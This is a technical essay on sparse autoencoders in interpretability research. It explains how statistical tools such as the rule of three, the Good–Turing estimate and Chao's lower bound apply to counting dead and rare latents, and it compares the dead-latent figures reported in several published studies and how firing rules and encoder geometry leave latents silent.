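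*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) uses cancer statistics to illustrate the problem. In 2006, New Zealand recorded 58 new cancer cases among Māori females under 30, covering only 37 of the 75 types the health ministry distinguished. If a type chosen in advance had no cases, the rule of three limits its share of cases to about 5%. A limit that covers all 75 types at once is about 13%.

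Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that correcting only for the latents that stayed silent makes the bound fail too often, even though the others need no bound. The correction selects latents by their silence, and a bound fails only when a latent stays silent. Suppose 20 latents fire independently, each with a density just above 3/N, and all the others fire constantly. There is a 38% chance that exactly one of the 20 stays silent. Correcting for one latent changes nothing, so the researcher would then report a bound of 3/N, which is too low. The error rate is therefore 38% instead of 5%.

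Colombi and colleagues prove that no bound that is always valid can shrink faster than ln(K/0.05)/N, where K is the number of silent latents. Using K instead of the total number of latents makes little difference when most latents are silent. With 22 million silent latents out of 34 million, the logarithm falls only from 20.3 to 19.9.

L0 can replace the dictionary size in this calculation. The densities add up to L0, so at most L0/b latents can have a density above b, however wide the dictionary is. Colombi and colleagues derive a bound of this kind from the sum of all the probabilities. For an L0 of 300 and 10 million tokens, their formula gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is slightly worse than the Bonferroni bound for 34 million latents but would be better for a dictionary of more than about 140 million.

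All these figures assume that tokens are independent. If we count documents instead, as for a single latent, the bound is about 0.2% of documents for a sample of 10,000 documents and a dictionary of 34 million latents.

### From butterflies to latents

We can bound every silent latent without knowing how many are alive. In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) reproduces his table, which lists 118 species caught exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on up to 15 times. I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with a simple alternating sum: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species.

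For an autoencoder, latents take the place of species and documents that of traps. A researcher records only whether each latent fired in each document, because firings cluster within documents. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, recommend the same kind of record for animals that live in flocks or herds. Let D be the number of documents, Q1 the number of latents that fired in exactly one document, and Q2 the number that fired in exactly two.

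By the Good–Turing estimate, the next document will activate about Q1/D latents that have never fired before. If we remove one document from the sample and then put it back, the latents that fired only in that document count as new. Each of the Q1 latents is new for exactly one choice of document, so the average number of new latents per document is Q1/D. Let qᵢ be the share of all documents in which latent i fires. A new document activates on average Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^D latents that were silent in the first D, and the expected value of Q1/D is Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^(D−1), which is practically the same.

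Good (1953) published the formula in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* and credited it to Alan Turing. Each of Good's observations was one animal of one species, so his result was the probability that the next animal belongs to a new species. A document, however, activates many latents at once. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) found in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* that the same formula works in this case, except that the result is the expected number of latents the next document will activate for the first time, which can exceed 1. They also proved that, for large samples, no other estimator can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

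Suppose that 10,000 documents activate 100,000 latents, of which 4,000 fire in exactly one document and 1,000 in exactly two. The next document should activate about 0.4 new latents on average. Ayed and colleagues derived a 95% interval for this estimate, which here runs from about 0.36 to 0.60. The interval makes no assumption about how firing frequencies are distributed, but it assumes that latents fire independently of each other, so it is probably too narrow for a real autoencoder.

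The rate falls as the sample grows. When Ayed and colleagues applied the estimator to DNA from people of European descent, it predicted that the next person would add about 56 new genetic variants after 20 people had been sampled, and about 22 after 40.

Many live latents can remain unseen even when new ones rarely appear. If each token in the skewed dictionary example is treated as a separate document, then after 10 million tokens the next one would activate an average of 0.21 new latents out of 300 active ones. More than 99.9% of firings would come from latents that the researcher has already seen, while 6.2 million live latents would remain unseen.

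### Chao's lower bound

To convert a discovery rate into a number of latents, we need to know how rare the unseen latents are. Anne Chao's estimator gauges this from the latents that fired once or twice.

In the example, a latent that fired in one of 10,000 documents seems to have a frequency of 1 in 10,000. That is too high on average, because many of these latents are rarer and just happened to fire. The Good–Turing method estimates their average frequency as 2Q2/(Q1 × D), which is 2,000/(4,000 × 10,000), or 1 in 20,000. Latents that never fired should on average be no more common than latents that fired once. Together they produce 0.4 firings per document (counting at most one per latent), and if each produces at most 1/20,000, there must be at least 0.4 × 20,000 = 8,000 of them. In general,

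live but unseen latents ≥ Q1² / (2 × Q2)

Chao's exact formula multiplies this by (D − 1)/D, which makes no visible difference here. Chao and Colwell derive the bound from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so it holds for expected counts whatever the frequencies are. Their variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 7,300 to 8,800 in this example. The interval covers only random error in estimating the lower bound, so the true number of live latents could be far above 8,800.

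The number of silent latents is an upper bound on how many of them are alive, whereas the number of unseen species in a rainforest has no upper bound. Efron and Thisted (1976) make this point about unseen species in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, which estimates how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. He could have known a million extra words so rare that all of them together would be expected to appear once in his collected works. If the dictionary in the example has 20,000 silent latents, then about 8,000 to 20,000 of them are alive and at most about 12,000 are dead.

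Calling all 20,000 silent latents dead would therefore be wrong for at least 40% of them, and resetting them all would destroy thousands of working detectors. The estimate doesn't identify which latents are alive, so researchers can't use it to choose which ones to keep.

### When the estimate is too low or too high

Chao's bound is close to the true number only if the unseen latents are about as common as those seen once. Frequent latents can vary as much as they like, because they hardly affect Q1 or Q2. The skewed dictionary shows what happens when the rare ones vary. With each token again as a separate document:

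| | After 10 million tokens | After 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that fired once | 2.11 million | 1.84 million |
| Latents that fired twice | 0.85 million | 0.93 million |
| Chao's lower bound | 2.6 million | 1.82 million |
| Live latents that never fired | 6.2 million | 1.84 million |

At 10 million tokens, the bound is less than half the number of unseen latents. Most unseen latents have a density of 10⁻⁸, but nearly all the latents that fired twice have a density of 10⁻⁷, so the estimate overstates how often the unseen latents fire. At 100 million tokens, almost all the latents still unseen have the same density, and the bound is nearly exact. It is this accurate because the invented table contains no latents with a density below 10⁻⁸, whereas a real dictionary may always contain a rarer group.

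Errors in Q1 have a large effect on the estimate because the formula squares it. Colombi and colleagues describe how DNA sequencing errors create large numbers of spurious rare species. The autoencoder equivalent is a latent whose pre-activation barely exceeds the threshold on one odd token. If 1,000 of the 4,000 single firings in the example were of this kind, removing them would lower the bound from 8,000 to 4,500. Such a latent is alive by definition because it fires on some input, but it may not detect anything. Raising the firing threshold would remove many of these cases but also change all the counts, so an estimate is valid only for the firing rule used to produce it.

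Duplicate documents have the opposite effect and lower the bound. If the sample contains the same page twice, a latent that fired only on that page moves from Q1 to Q2. Moving 500 latents this way would cut the bound to about 4,100, even though the autoencoder hasn't changed. Removing duplicates first is therefore essential.

As with a single latent's density, the weights must stay frozen during the count.

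### How far the estimate extends

A researcher may want to know how many silent latents would fire if the sample were larger. Good and Toulmin's formula answers this for a further sample t times the size of the first:

new latents = Q1 × t − Q2 × t² + Q3 × t³ − …

The probability that a latent with λ expected firings is silent in the first sample and fires in the second is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λt)). Expanding the bracket in powers of t and summing over all latents gives a series whose coefficients are the expected values of Q1, Q2 and so on, with alternating signs. With t = 1, this is the sum used to answer Corbet's question.

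The formula quickly becomes unstable when t exceeds 1. With t = 2, the term for latents that fired in exactly 20 documents has a weight of 2²⁰, so adding or removing one such latent changes the estimate by about a million. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes the estimator as reliable up to a doubling of the sample and potentially unstable beyond it.

Smoothing the series helps up to a point. Efron and Thisted used a transformation to shrink the later terms when they estimated how many new words would turn up in ten times as much Shakespeare. With 9 terms they got about 45,000, with a standard error of 4,000. With 19 terms they got 54,000, with a standard error of 700,000. Using fewer terms reduces the random error but can introduce a large bias, and we can't tell from the data how large it is.

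Orlitsky and colleagues cut the series off at a random point and average over the possible cut-offs, so that errors of opposite sign partly cancel. They prove that their estimators are accurate for values of t up to a multiple of ln N, where N is the sample size, and that no estimator can do better for every possible distribution. Since ln N is about 9 for 10,000 documents and 14 for a million, running a hundred times as many documents raises the limit on t by only about half.

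One can try to get past this limit by assuming a shape for the distribution of densities. Chao and Colwell's extrapolation in effect treats all unseen latents as equally frequent. In the example with 8,000 unseen latents, it predicts that another 10,000 documents would activate about 3,150 of them and that finding 90% would take about 46,000 additional documents in total. The first prediction is easy to test by running the documents, but the second depends on there being no rarer latents, which can't be determined from the original sample.

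A model can fit the observed counts well and still fail when extrapolated too far. Efron and Thisted fitted a model of Fisher's to the number of words that Shakespeare used once, twice and so on up to 40 times. It matched the counts closely, and its forecast for a second body of work of the same size agreed with Good and Toulmin's to within 0.5%. But it also implied that Shakespeare had an infinite vocabulary, so they knew it must ultimately fail. Extrapolating a smooth histogram of firing densities far below the lowest measurable density could mislead a researcher in the same way.

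Like the bound for a single latent, these forecasts all depend on the new text resembling the old. Efron and Thisted wouldn't expect their forecast to hold if the newly discovered Shakespeare works were all business letters.

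## Dead and rare latents counted in trained autoencoders

Published counts of dead latents come from samples of 100,000 to about 100 million activations. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would almost certainly show up in the largest of these samples but probably not in the smallest. The reported percentages are therefore hard to compare without knowing which firing densities each test could detect.

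### The tests behind the counts

Bricken and colleagues ran the longest test, on 100 million examples. Of the 4,096 latents in the autoencoder they studied most closely, 168 (4%) never fired during the test, and another 292 (7%) fired on fewer than one example in a million. Templeton et al. and Gao et al. used 10 million tokens for much wider autoencoders. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on language, vision, protein and genome models, and counted firings on 100,000 held-out examples.

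Researchers who apply autoencoders in other fields have chosen their own windows for counting a latent as dead. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They changed their training library's default so that a latent counted as dead after 100,000 tokens without firing. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) studied DeepMind's forecasting model GraphCast and used a window of 5 million activations.

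| Test | Latents | Activations | Lowest density excluded | Share silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, training window | 512 to 131,072 | 102 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | – |
| Bricken and colleagues, finished autoencoder | 4,096 | 100 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4% |
| Templeton and colleagues | 1 million | 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2% |
| Templeton and colleagues | 4 million | 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 35% |
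| Templeton and colleagues | 34 million | 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 65% |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-2, no countermeasures | 2 million | 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | up to 90% |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4, with countermeasures | 16 million | 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7% |
| MacMillan and Ouellette, training window | 2,048 to 16,384 | 5 million | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Simon and colleagues, training window | 8,192 | 256,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
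| Simon and colleagues, finished autoencoders | 8,192 | 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | under 5% to over 95% |
| Bouzid and colleagues, training window | 16,384 | 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | – |

The excluded densities come from the rule of three, so they apply to one latent chosen in advance and assume that its activations are independent. They also assume fixed weights, but the weights change during a training window.

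The independence assumption is more accurate for some of these tests than for others. Bricken and colleagues took 250 activations from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them together before training, so a window of 102 million activations contains an average of two or three from each passage. In the worst case, where a latent fires either on every token of a passage or on none, the design effect is about 3.6, and the excluded density rises only from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁷.

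The weather model is at the other extreme. Each snapshot of the atmosphere supplies 40,962 activations, one for every point on GraphCast's internal grid, so 5 million activations cover about 122 snapshots, or one month of weather at four snapshots a day. MacMillan and Ouellette found latents that follow Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year. If the autoencoder were trained on the snapshots in date order, a latent that fired only in the Arctic winter would be inactive for several windows in a row every summer. Shuffling the snapshots would prevent this.

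The choice of tokens also affects the counts. Bouzid and colleagues removed the fixed parts of the prompt and kept only the last of the 1,369 tokens that represent each X-ray image, which left about one token in fifteen. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens in all their experiments, so their counts can't show whether a latent fires only in longer contexts.

The same arithmetic applies to latents on online dashboards. For example, a dashboard built from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens covers 3.1 million tokens. A latent that never fires on those tokens could still have a density of about 10⁻⁶, or higher if its firings cluster.

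Papers also use "dead" to mean different things. MacMillan and Ouellette define a dead latent as one that hasn't been among the k strongest for 5 million activations. They also use the word when describing early experiments in which a few latents fired on every input and most of the dictionary was wasted.

### What happens to a latent called dead

The length of a training window matters most when mistaking a rare latent for a dead one does serious harm. Bricken and colleagues used the longest window and the most drastic treatment. They checked for silent latents at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, each time looking back over 12,500 steps. Each reset replaced both the encoder and the decoder direction, which erased the old latent. They kept the new encoder weights small so that the latent would fire only weakly at first.

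Training ran for a million steps, so these checks covered only the first tenth of it. A latent that went silent at step 200,000 was never reset. This is one way an autoencoder trained with resets can still end up with 168 silent latents.

Gao and colleagues instead trained silent latents with an auxiliary loss, usually weighted at 1/32. They flagged each latent that had been silent for 10 million tokens and, on every input, used the strongest 512 or so flagged latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. This loss slightly adjusts a flagged latent's weights to make it more useful, rather than resetting them, and the latent is unflagged as soon as it fires. A latent that was merely rare may change a little, but it isn't erased.

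MacMillan and Ouellette used the same auxiliary loss, as did Bouzid and colleagues and, in some runs, Simon and colleagues. That makes their shorter windows easier to defend. On a window of 100,000 independent tokens, a latent with a density of 10⁻⁵ has a 37% chance of being silent, so the autoencoder would often flag it as dead. Resetting the flagged latents would destroy many working ones, whereas the auxiliary loss would only disturb them.

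Gao and colleagues did use resets for the ReLU autoencoders they trained on GPT-2 for comparison, with the same 10-million-token definition of a dead latent. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ had a 37% chance of counting as dead at each of the four resets, so it would have survived all four only about one time in six.

Window lengths also compare differently when measured in training steps, because batch sizes vary so much. Bricken and colleagues' window is 12,500 steps long. Gao and colleagues mostly used batches of 131,072 tokens, so 10 million tokens took them 76 steps, and Bouzid and colleagues' window lasts 12 steps. The weights change much less over 12 steps than over 12,500. A short window therefore reflects a latent's current state better, but it is a much weaker test of whether the latent is rare.

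### Why the silent share rose with width

In Templeton and colleagues' three autoencoders, the share of silent latents rose from 2% to 65% as the dictionary grew from 1 million to 34 million latents. About 1.0 million latents fired in the smallest autoencoder, 2.7 million in the middle one and 11.7 million in the largest. Widening the dictionary eightfold, from 4 million to 34 million, gave about four times as many firing latents.

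L0 was below 300 in all three autoencoders, so the average latent would fire at most about 2,900 times across the sample in the smallest autoencoder and at most 89 times in the largest. Some of the rise from 2% to 65% could therefore come from latents that became rarer rather than died.

Counting the smallest dictionary's silent latents on a shorter sample takes little compute and would show how much of the 65% lower densities could explain. A latent's chance of staying silent depends only on its density multiplied by the number of tokens. If the largest dictionary had the same spread of densities as the smallest, but with every density divided by 32, its silent share on 10 million tokens would equal the smallest dictionary's silent share on 312,500 tokens. If only about 2% of the smallest dictionary's latents were still silent on that shorter sample, lower densities of this kind couldn't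 explain the 65%. If 30% were silent, they could explain nearly half of it.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the number of silent latents depends heavily on how the autoencoder is trained. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were silent in a GPT-2 autoencoder with 2 million latents, 32 of them active on each token. The average latent in that autoencoder fires about 150 times in 10 million tokens, more often than the average latent in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder. With countermeasures, only 7% were silent in a GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million latents. The countermeasures were the auxiliary loss and starting each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. When the researchers applied either or both to the GPT-2 autoencoder, the number of silent latents rose early in training and then generally fell.

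The difference between 65% and 7% may not be due to the countermeasures alone. The two autoencoders also differ in the model they study, the layer, the firing rule and the passage length, and the GPT-4 training run stopped before the autoencoder had converged. The comparison within GPT-2 is better evidence, because the share of silent latents fell while the model and dictionary size stayed the same.

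Even when few latents are silent, some may not be useful. The auxiliary loss trains silent latents to reconstruct leftover error, and a latent could do that without representing anything a person would recognise.

These percentages also come from 2024 autoencoders that used plain ReLU or TopK, which are now legacy designs. There is no typical rate of dead latents that a researcher could assume for a new autoencoder. Simon and colleagues could always train an autoencoder with no dead latents on language models, but on many protein and vision models, even their best settings left most latents dead.

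### The ultralow density cluster

The percentage of dead latents doesn't show how often the remaining latents fire. Bricken and colleagues therefore plotted the density of every latent in a histogram with a logarithmic scale. They used it to judge their training runs by how many features an autoencoder had recovered and how rare the rarest of them were.

The histogram with humps near 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ comes from one of these runs. The researchers suspected that the higher-density hump was two humps, one near 10⁻⁵ and one near 10⁻³. In small experiments, a gap often separated the meaningful latents from the ultralow density cluster, but the two groups overlapped in wide autoencoders with a strong sparsity penalty, so density alone was not enough to distinguish them.

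Bricken and colleagues separated the groups again by adding two measurements, each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions. The dot product helps because a latent that reconstructs what it detects must have broadly similar encoder and decoder directions, while a random decoder direction usually gives a dot product close to zero. A researcher can get both numbers from the weights without waiting for the latent to fire.

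The sample also affects how many latents fall into the cluster and how many count as dead. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ fires about ten times in 100 million examples, so it would almost certainly have been among the 292 ultralow latents in the 4,096-latent autoencoder. On 10 million examples, it would have had a 37% chance of never firing and being counted as dead. A histogram can't show this directly, because a logarithmic axis can't include zero and the lowest nonzero density measurable on N tokens is 1/N.

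In his replication, Nanda used a far higher cut-off, counting latents as rare if their density was below 10⁻⁴. These made up about 60% of the dictionary, but removing them all lowered the autoencoder's score on his measure of reconstruction only from 92% to 91%.

Nanda's treatment of rare latents may explain part of the difference. Every 120 million tokens, he reset the latents with a density below 10⁻⁵, including those that still fired. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the rare latents began to fire often enough to exceed this cut-off, so he no longer reset them. By 2 billion tokens, most had densities between about 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. That is several hundred times the density of the cluster near 10⁻⁷, so a fixed cut-off such as one in a million would have missed Nanda's cluster completely.

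Although nearly all of these latents shared an encoder direction, their decoder directions had little in common. Nanda tried to remove the cluster by forcing a new autoencoder to avoid the shared direction, but another cluster formed around a different direction.

In February 2024, three Anthropic researchers published an explanation of the cluster. They found that its latents have almost all of their encoder weight on a few of the language model's neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. The meaningful latents have similar weight on these neurons, but also a lot of weight on others.

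The researchers think that the rare latents never learned a useful decoder direction. Whenever such a latent fires, it adds to the sparsity penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training makes it fire less. This shrinks its weights on the neurons that vary from token to token. Its weights on the weakly active neurons grow, because this also reduces its firing.

For example, suppose a neuron's output is always close to 0 and the shared bias for this neuron is 0.05. The autoencoder subtracts the bias before encoding, so the encoder receives about −0.05 on every token. If a latent's encoder weight for this neuron is 2, the latent's pre-activation falls by 0.1, as if its own bias were 0.1 lower. With twenty such neurons, the pre-activation falls by 2.

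The offsets are the same for every latent, so all the latents that training pushes toward silence move in the same direction. That direction comes from the language model's neurons and the average of the data, which would explain why Nanda found it again with a different seed. The shared direction would also explain why 95% of the rare latents fired on the same input. If the weakly active neurons behave unusually on one input, the offset that silences these latents disappears for all of them at once.

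On this account, the direction reflects something real about the model, but the cluster is an artefact of training. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the sparsity penalty was killing latents before they learned a useful direction.

The evidence is good for where the encoder weights are, but weaker for how the latents got there. The researchers observed the weights' positions, and the decoder directions looked no different from random ones, as one would expect if the latents had never learned to reconstruct anything. Their explanation of how this happened is a hypothesis, in a note that asks readers to treat its results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. Nanda later trained autoencoders on the output of a layer in another model, rather than on its neurons, and got truly dead latents but few ultralow ones. That fits the hypothesis, although the change of model could also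 explain the result.

If the explanation is right, most latents in the cluster are still dying. A latent's encoder weights change only when it fires, so it changes more slowly as it fires less, and training can easily end before it is completely dead. Bricken and colleagues found that longer training killed more of these latents, which supports the explanation. The late rise in Nanda's densities is evidence against it, at least for his autoencoder, because latents that were steadily dying should have fired less often.

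### A rare latent with a clear meaning

Rare latents can be meaningful, and the cluster does not show that most are meaningless. Bouzid and colleagues counted firings on 500,000 random token positions from their radiology data. One latent fired on only 159 of them, about 0.03%, but was among the easiest in the autoencoder to interpret. It responds to an elevated hemidiaphragm, meaning that one half of the muscle below the lungs sits higher than normal.

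To measure how interpretable a latent was, they gave GPT-4o examples on which the latent fired and examples on which it didn't, and asked for a short description. GPT-4o then used only the description to predict whether the latent would fire on new examples. The F1 score for these predictions combines the share of predicted firings that were correct with the share of actual firings that were predicted. The hemidiaphragm latent scored 0.97, while guessing gives about 0.5 on a balanced test.

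That score rests on few examples. The researchers split the data in half by patient, using one half to write descriptions and the other to test them, which left roughly 80 of the 159 firings for testing. They also tested only on the strongest fifth of a latent's firings, which could leave as few as 16. This is enough to show that the strong firings have a clear meaning, but the weak ones might not have one.

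Bouzid and colleagues found no correlation between how often a latent fired and its F1 score, so more frequent latents were not easier to interpret. The most frequent latent fired on 99.3% of positions and scored 0.40, worse than guessing. Nearly half of the 16,384 latents scored below 0.5, and only 288 scored above 0.75.

The hemidiaphragm latent is hundreds or thousands of times denser than the ultralow density cluster, so it doesn't show that latents with a density of 10⁻⁷ have meanings. It is rare for its own dictionary, where 256 latents are active on each token and the average density is therefore one in 64, about 50 times that of this latent.

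Its density would also be much lower on ordinary text. If radiology reports made up one token in 10,000 of a general corpus, and the latent fired on nothing else, its density would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸. It would then have a 73% chance of not firing in 10 million tokens. The latent itself would be unchanged, but a researcher who looked only at densities would place it below the ultralow density cluster.

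### What a firing density leaves out

Density doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires, so a latent that barely exceeds the threshold on a thousand tokens has the same density as one that fires strongly on a thousand tokens. This matters for rare latents, because a handful of weak firings can come from noise. The strength of the firings, or the passages in which they occur, would help to distinguish noise from a real feature.

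A latent's density also doesn't give the frequency of the concept it represents. Bouzid and colleagues' autoencoder has two latents described as "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm". If each fires on only some instances of the concept, each is rarer than the concept. So an auditor who finds that a latent for a dangerous subject fires once in a million tokens can't conclude that the subject is that rare.

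A latent's density also doesn't show whether the language model uses what the latent detects. To find out, Bricken and colleagues removed a latent's contribution from the model's activations and measured how the predictions changed. That experiment needs inputs on which the latent fires, so it is impossible for a latent with no recorded firings and imprecise for one with two or three.

### The plateau at 100,000 examples

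Simon and colleagues justify their short test by showing that the share of dead latents levels off at around 100,000 examples in all the types of model they studied, so there seems little reason to use a larger sample. This argument is reasonable for their own dictionaries, but it doesn't carry over to dictionaries with millions of latents.

When the sample grows from N to 10N tokens, the share of silent latents falls mainly because latents with densities between about 1/(10N) and 1/N start to fire. If the share stays flat, few latents lie in that range, though some may lie far below it.

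In each of two hypothetical dictionaries, half the latents have a density of 10⁻³. The remaining latents are dead in the first dictionary and have a density of 10⁻⁷ in the second.

| Tokens | Silent share, half dead | Silent share, half at 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 49.5% |
| 1 million | 50% | 45% |
| 10 million | 50% | 18% |
| 100 million | 50% | practically 0 |

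The two curves are almost identical up to 100,000 tokens. A researcher who stopped there would report 50% of latents dead in both cases and be completely wrong about the second. Bricken and colleagues reported humps near 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷, so densities this far apart do occur.

Many of Simon and colleagues' autoencoders probably have a real plateau. In models where the average activation is large compared with its variation, most latents either fire on nearly everything or never fire, so few have densities in between. In language models, the researchers could train autoencoders without any dead latents, so the curve can't fall any further once it reaches zero.

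Even so, their formula for untrained autoencoders implies that the number of latents counted as dead keeps falling slowly as more samples are checked, and never truly levels off. This is because the largest fluctuation in normally distributed data grows with the number of samples, from 3.7 standard deviations in 10,000 samples to 4.8 in a million. When the average activation is five times the typical variation, the formula predicts a fall of about 390 latents between 100,000 and 10 million samples in a dictionary of 8,192. The same proportional fall in a dictionary of 34 million would be about 1.6 million latents.

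Heavier tails can prolong the decline. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest fluctuation in 100,000 samples was typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for normally distributed data.

Width makes the biggest difference. Simon and colleagues' autoencoders activate 64 of their 8,192 latents on each example, so an average latent fires about 780 times in 100,000 examples. Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder would need at least 87 million tokens for its average latent to fire that often. By the same measure, their sample of 10 million tokens is equivalent to at most about 11,000 of Simon and colleagues' examples, well short of where the curve levelled off.

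This conversion assumes that densities are spread the same way in both dictionaries, only lower in the wider one. The real requirement could well be higher. Bricken and colleagues found that their wider autoencoders recovered more features, including rarer ones, so the range of densities probably extends lower as a dictionary grows.

A researcher can count the latents that have fired exactly once instead of judging by eye whether a curve is flat. Dividing that count by N, the number of tokens sampled, gives the Good–Turing estimate of the expected number of latents that the next token will activate for the first time. If 40 latents have fired once, the number that have never fired will initially fall at a rate of about 40 per 2.7-fold increase in the sample.

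Counting the latents that have fired exactly once separates the two imaginary dictionaries at 100,000 tokens, where their curves still look the same. If each dictionary has 8,192 latents, the one with rare latents would have about 40 that had fired exactly once, or 0.5%, while the one with dead latents would have almost none. In a dictionary of 34 million latents, 0.5% would be about 170,000 latents, which are easy to count even though the corresponding slope is almost invisible on a plot.

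## How firing rules and encoder geometry keep latents silent

A latent can stay silent because its threshold is too high or its pre-activation is too low. The firing rule sets the threshold. The pre-activation depends on the encoder's weights and the model's average activation, and that average can silence a latent before training begins.

### One set of pre-activations under four rules

Take five latents and two tokens. The last column gives the threshold that each latent would have under JumpReLU.

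| Latent | Pre-activation on token 1 | Pre-activation on token 2 | JumpReLU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| E | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| F | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| G | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| H | −2.0 | −2.1 | 0.5 |

The same numbers produce different sets of active latents:

| Rule | Active on token 1 | Active on token 2 | Silent on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | D, E, F, G | D, E, F | H |
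| TopK, k = 2 | D, E | D, F | G, H |
| BatchTopK in training, average of 2 | D, E, F | D | G, H |
| BatchTopK after training, threshold 1.0 | D, E, F | none | G, H |
| JumpReLU | D, F, G | F | E, H |

Only H is silent under every rule. Stronger latents keep G out of the top k under TopK, but G fires under JumpReLU, where its threshold is low. E is the second-strongest latent on the first token but falls just short of its JumpReLU threshold.

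During training, BatchTopK keeps the four highest pre-activations in this batch of two tokens, and three of them belong to token 1. D fires on token 2 with a value of 0.9, but it wouldn't fire in a batch where four other pre-activations were higher. After training, a fixed threshold is used instead, so whether D fires no longer depends on the rest of the batch. Stevens's *Training SAEs* provides code that sets this threshold to a running average of the lowest pre-activation kept in each training batch. If that average is 1.0, D no longer fires on token 2. A latent that fires only in batches with an unusually low cut-off can therefore stop firing when training ends, although its weights haven't changed.

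The comparison is artificial, because an autoencoder trained with one rule develops weights that suit it. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with TopK and then replaced it with a fixed threshold. The threshold worked as well as TopK when it let through fewer latents per token than in training, but worse when it let through more. So although lowering the threshold on a trained autoencoder easily makes silent latents fire, many of the extra firings may be noise.

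### What a higher threshold removes and what it hides

Weak firings are often less specific than strong ones. Gao and colleagues described latents by short patterns of tokens and measured the share of each latent's firings that the patterns covered. This share was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK autoencoders as for ReLU autoencoders of the same width and similar L0, while the patterns' precision was only slightly lower. They took this as evidence that TopK produces fewer spurious firings by setting small activations to zero.

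The threshold affects rare latents much more than common ones. Suppose a latent's pre-activations are normally distributed with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts its density from 1.3 × 10⁻³ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is still about 300 firings in 10 million tokens. If the mean is −5, the same change cuts the density from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹. Over the same number of tokens, the latent would go from about three expected firings to a 99% chance of none.

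The higher threshold removes nothing useful if those three firings were noise, but it hides meaningful firings if the sample contains only faint or indirect examples of what the latent detects.

### Latents that switch off when an adjective is added

Bolik and colleagues measured how easily a latent can stop firing when its subject is still present. In 200 sequences, they added up to five compatible adjectives to a noun and compared the latents active on the noun itself before and after. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents that fired on the bare noun stopped firing when adjectives were added. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer.

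Under TopK, some loss is unavoidable because a new latent can enter the top k only by displacing another. The main results come from an autoencoder for Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, and other models and types of autoencoder show the same pattern.

Bolik and colleagues traced the lost latents by applying the same autoencoder to earlier layers of the model. In the middle layers, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active at some earlier layer. About 80% of these had a pre-activation near zero on the noun, and few had a strongly negative one, so the model had mostly stopped activating them on that token without actively suppressing them. Latents with no earlier activity showed no consistent pattern.

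For a JumpReLU latent with threshold θ, "near zero" means anything from −θ to θ, which includes both latents that barely missed their threshold and latents with no response at all. We therefore can't tell from the study how many of the lost latents a slightly lower threshold would recover. Changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel" also changes the meaning a little, so it may be correct for some latents to switch off. Still, the researchers considered two harmless explanations, interference between overlapping directions and a more specific latent replacing a general one, and concluded that neither was enough to explain the losses.

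The result means that a sample can contain a latent's subject without activating the latent. If a rare subject comes up three times, and the latent has a 40% chance of missing each mention independently, it misses all three 6% of the time. The rule of three still gives an upper bound on how often the latent fires on text like the sample, but not on how often the subject occurs.

### Latents that start out dead

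Simon and colleagues used the split between the constant and varying parts of a pre-activation to predict how many latents start out dead. Before training, an autoencoder's biases are zero, so if μ is the model's average activation, a latent with encoder direction e has the pre-activation

e · x = e · μ + e · (x − μ)

They call the constant first term the shift and the varying second term the signal. To compare their sizes, they define

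γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension of the activations and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A large γ means that the shift dominates. This happens when a few dimensions have large, nearly constant values on every token.

A latent can then die in two ways. In death by ReLU, the shift is so negative that no signal raises the pre-activation above zero. In death by TopK, the pre-activation is sometimes positive, but k other latents always have higher ones. In the five-latent example, H looks like the first case, and G looks like the second under TopK.

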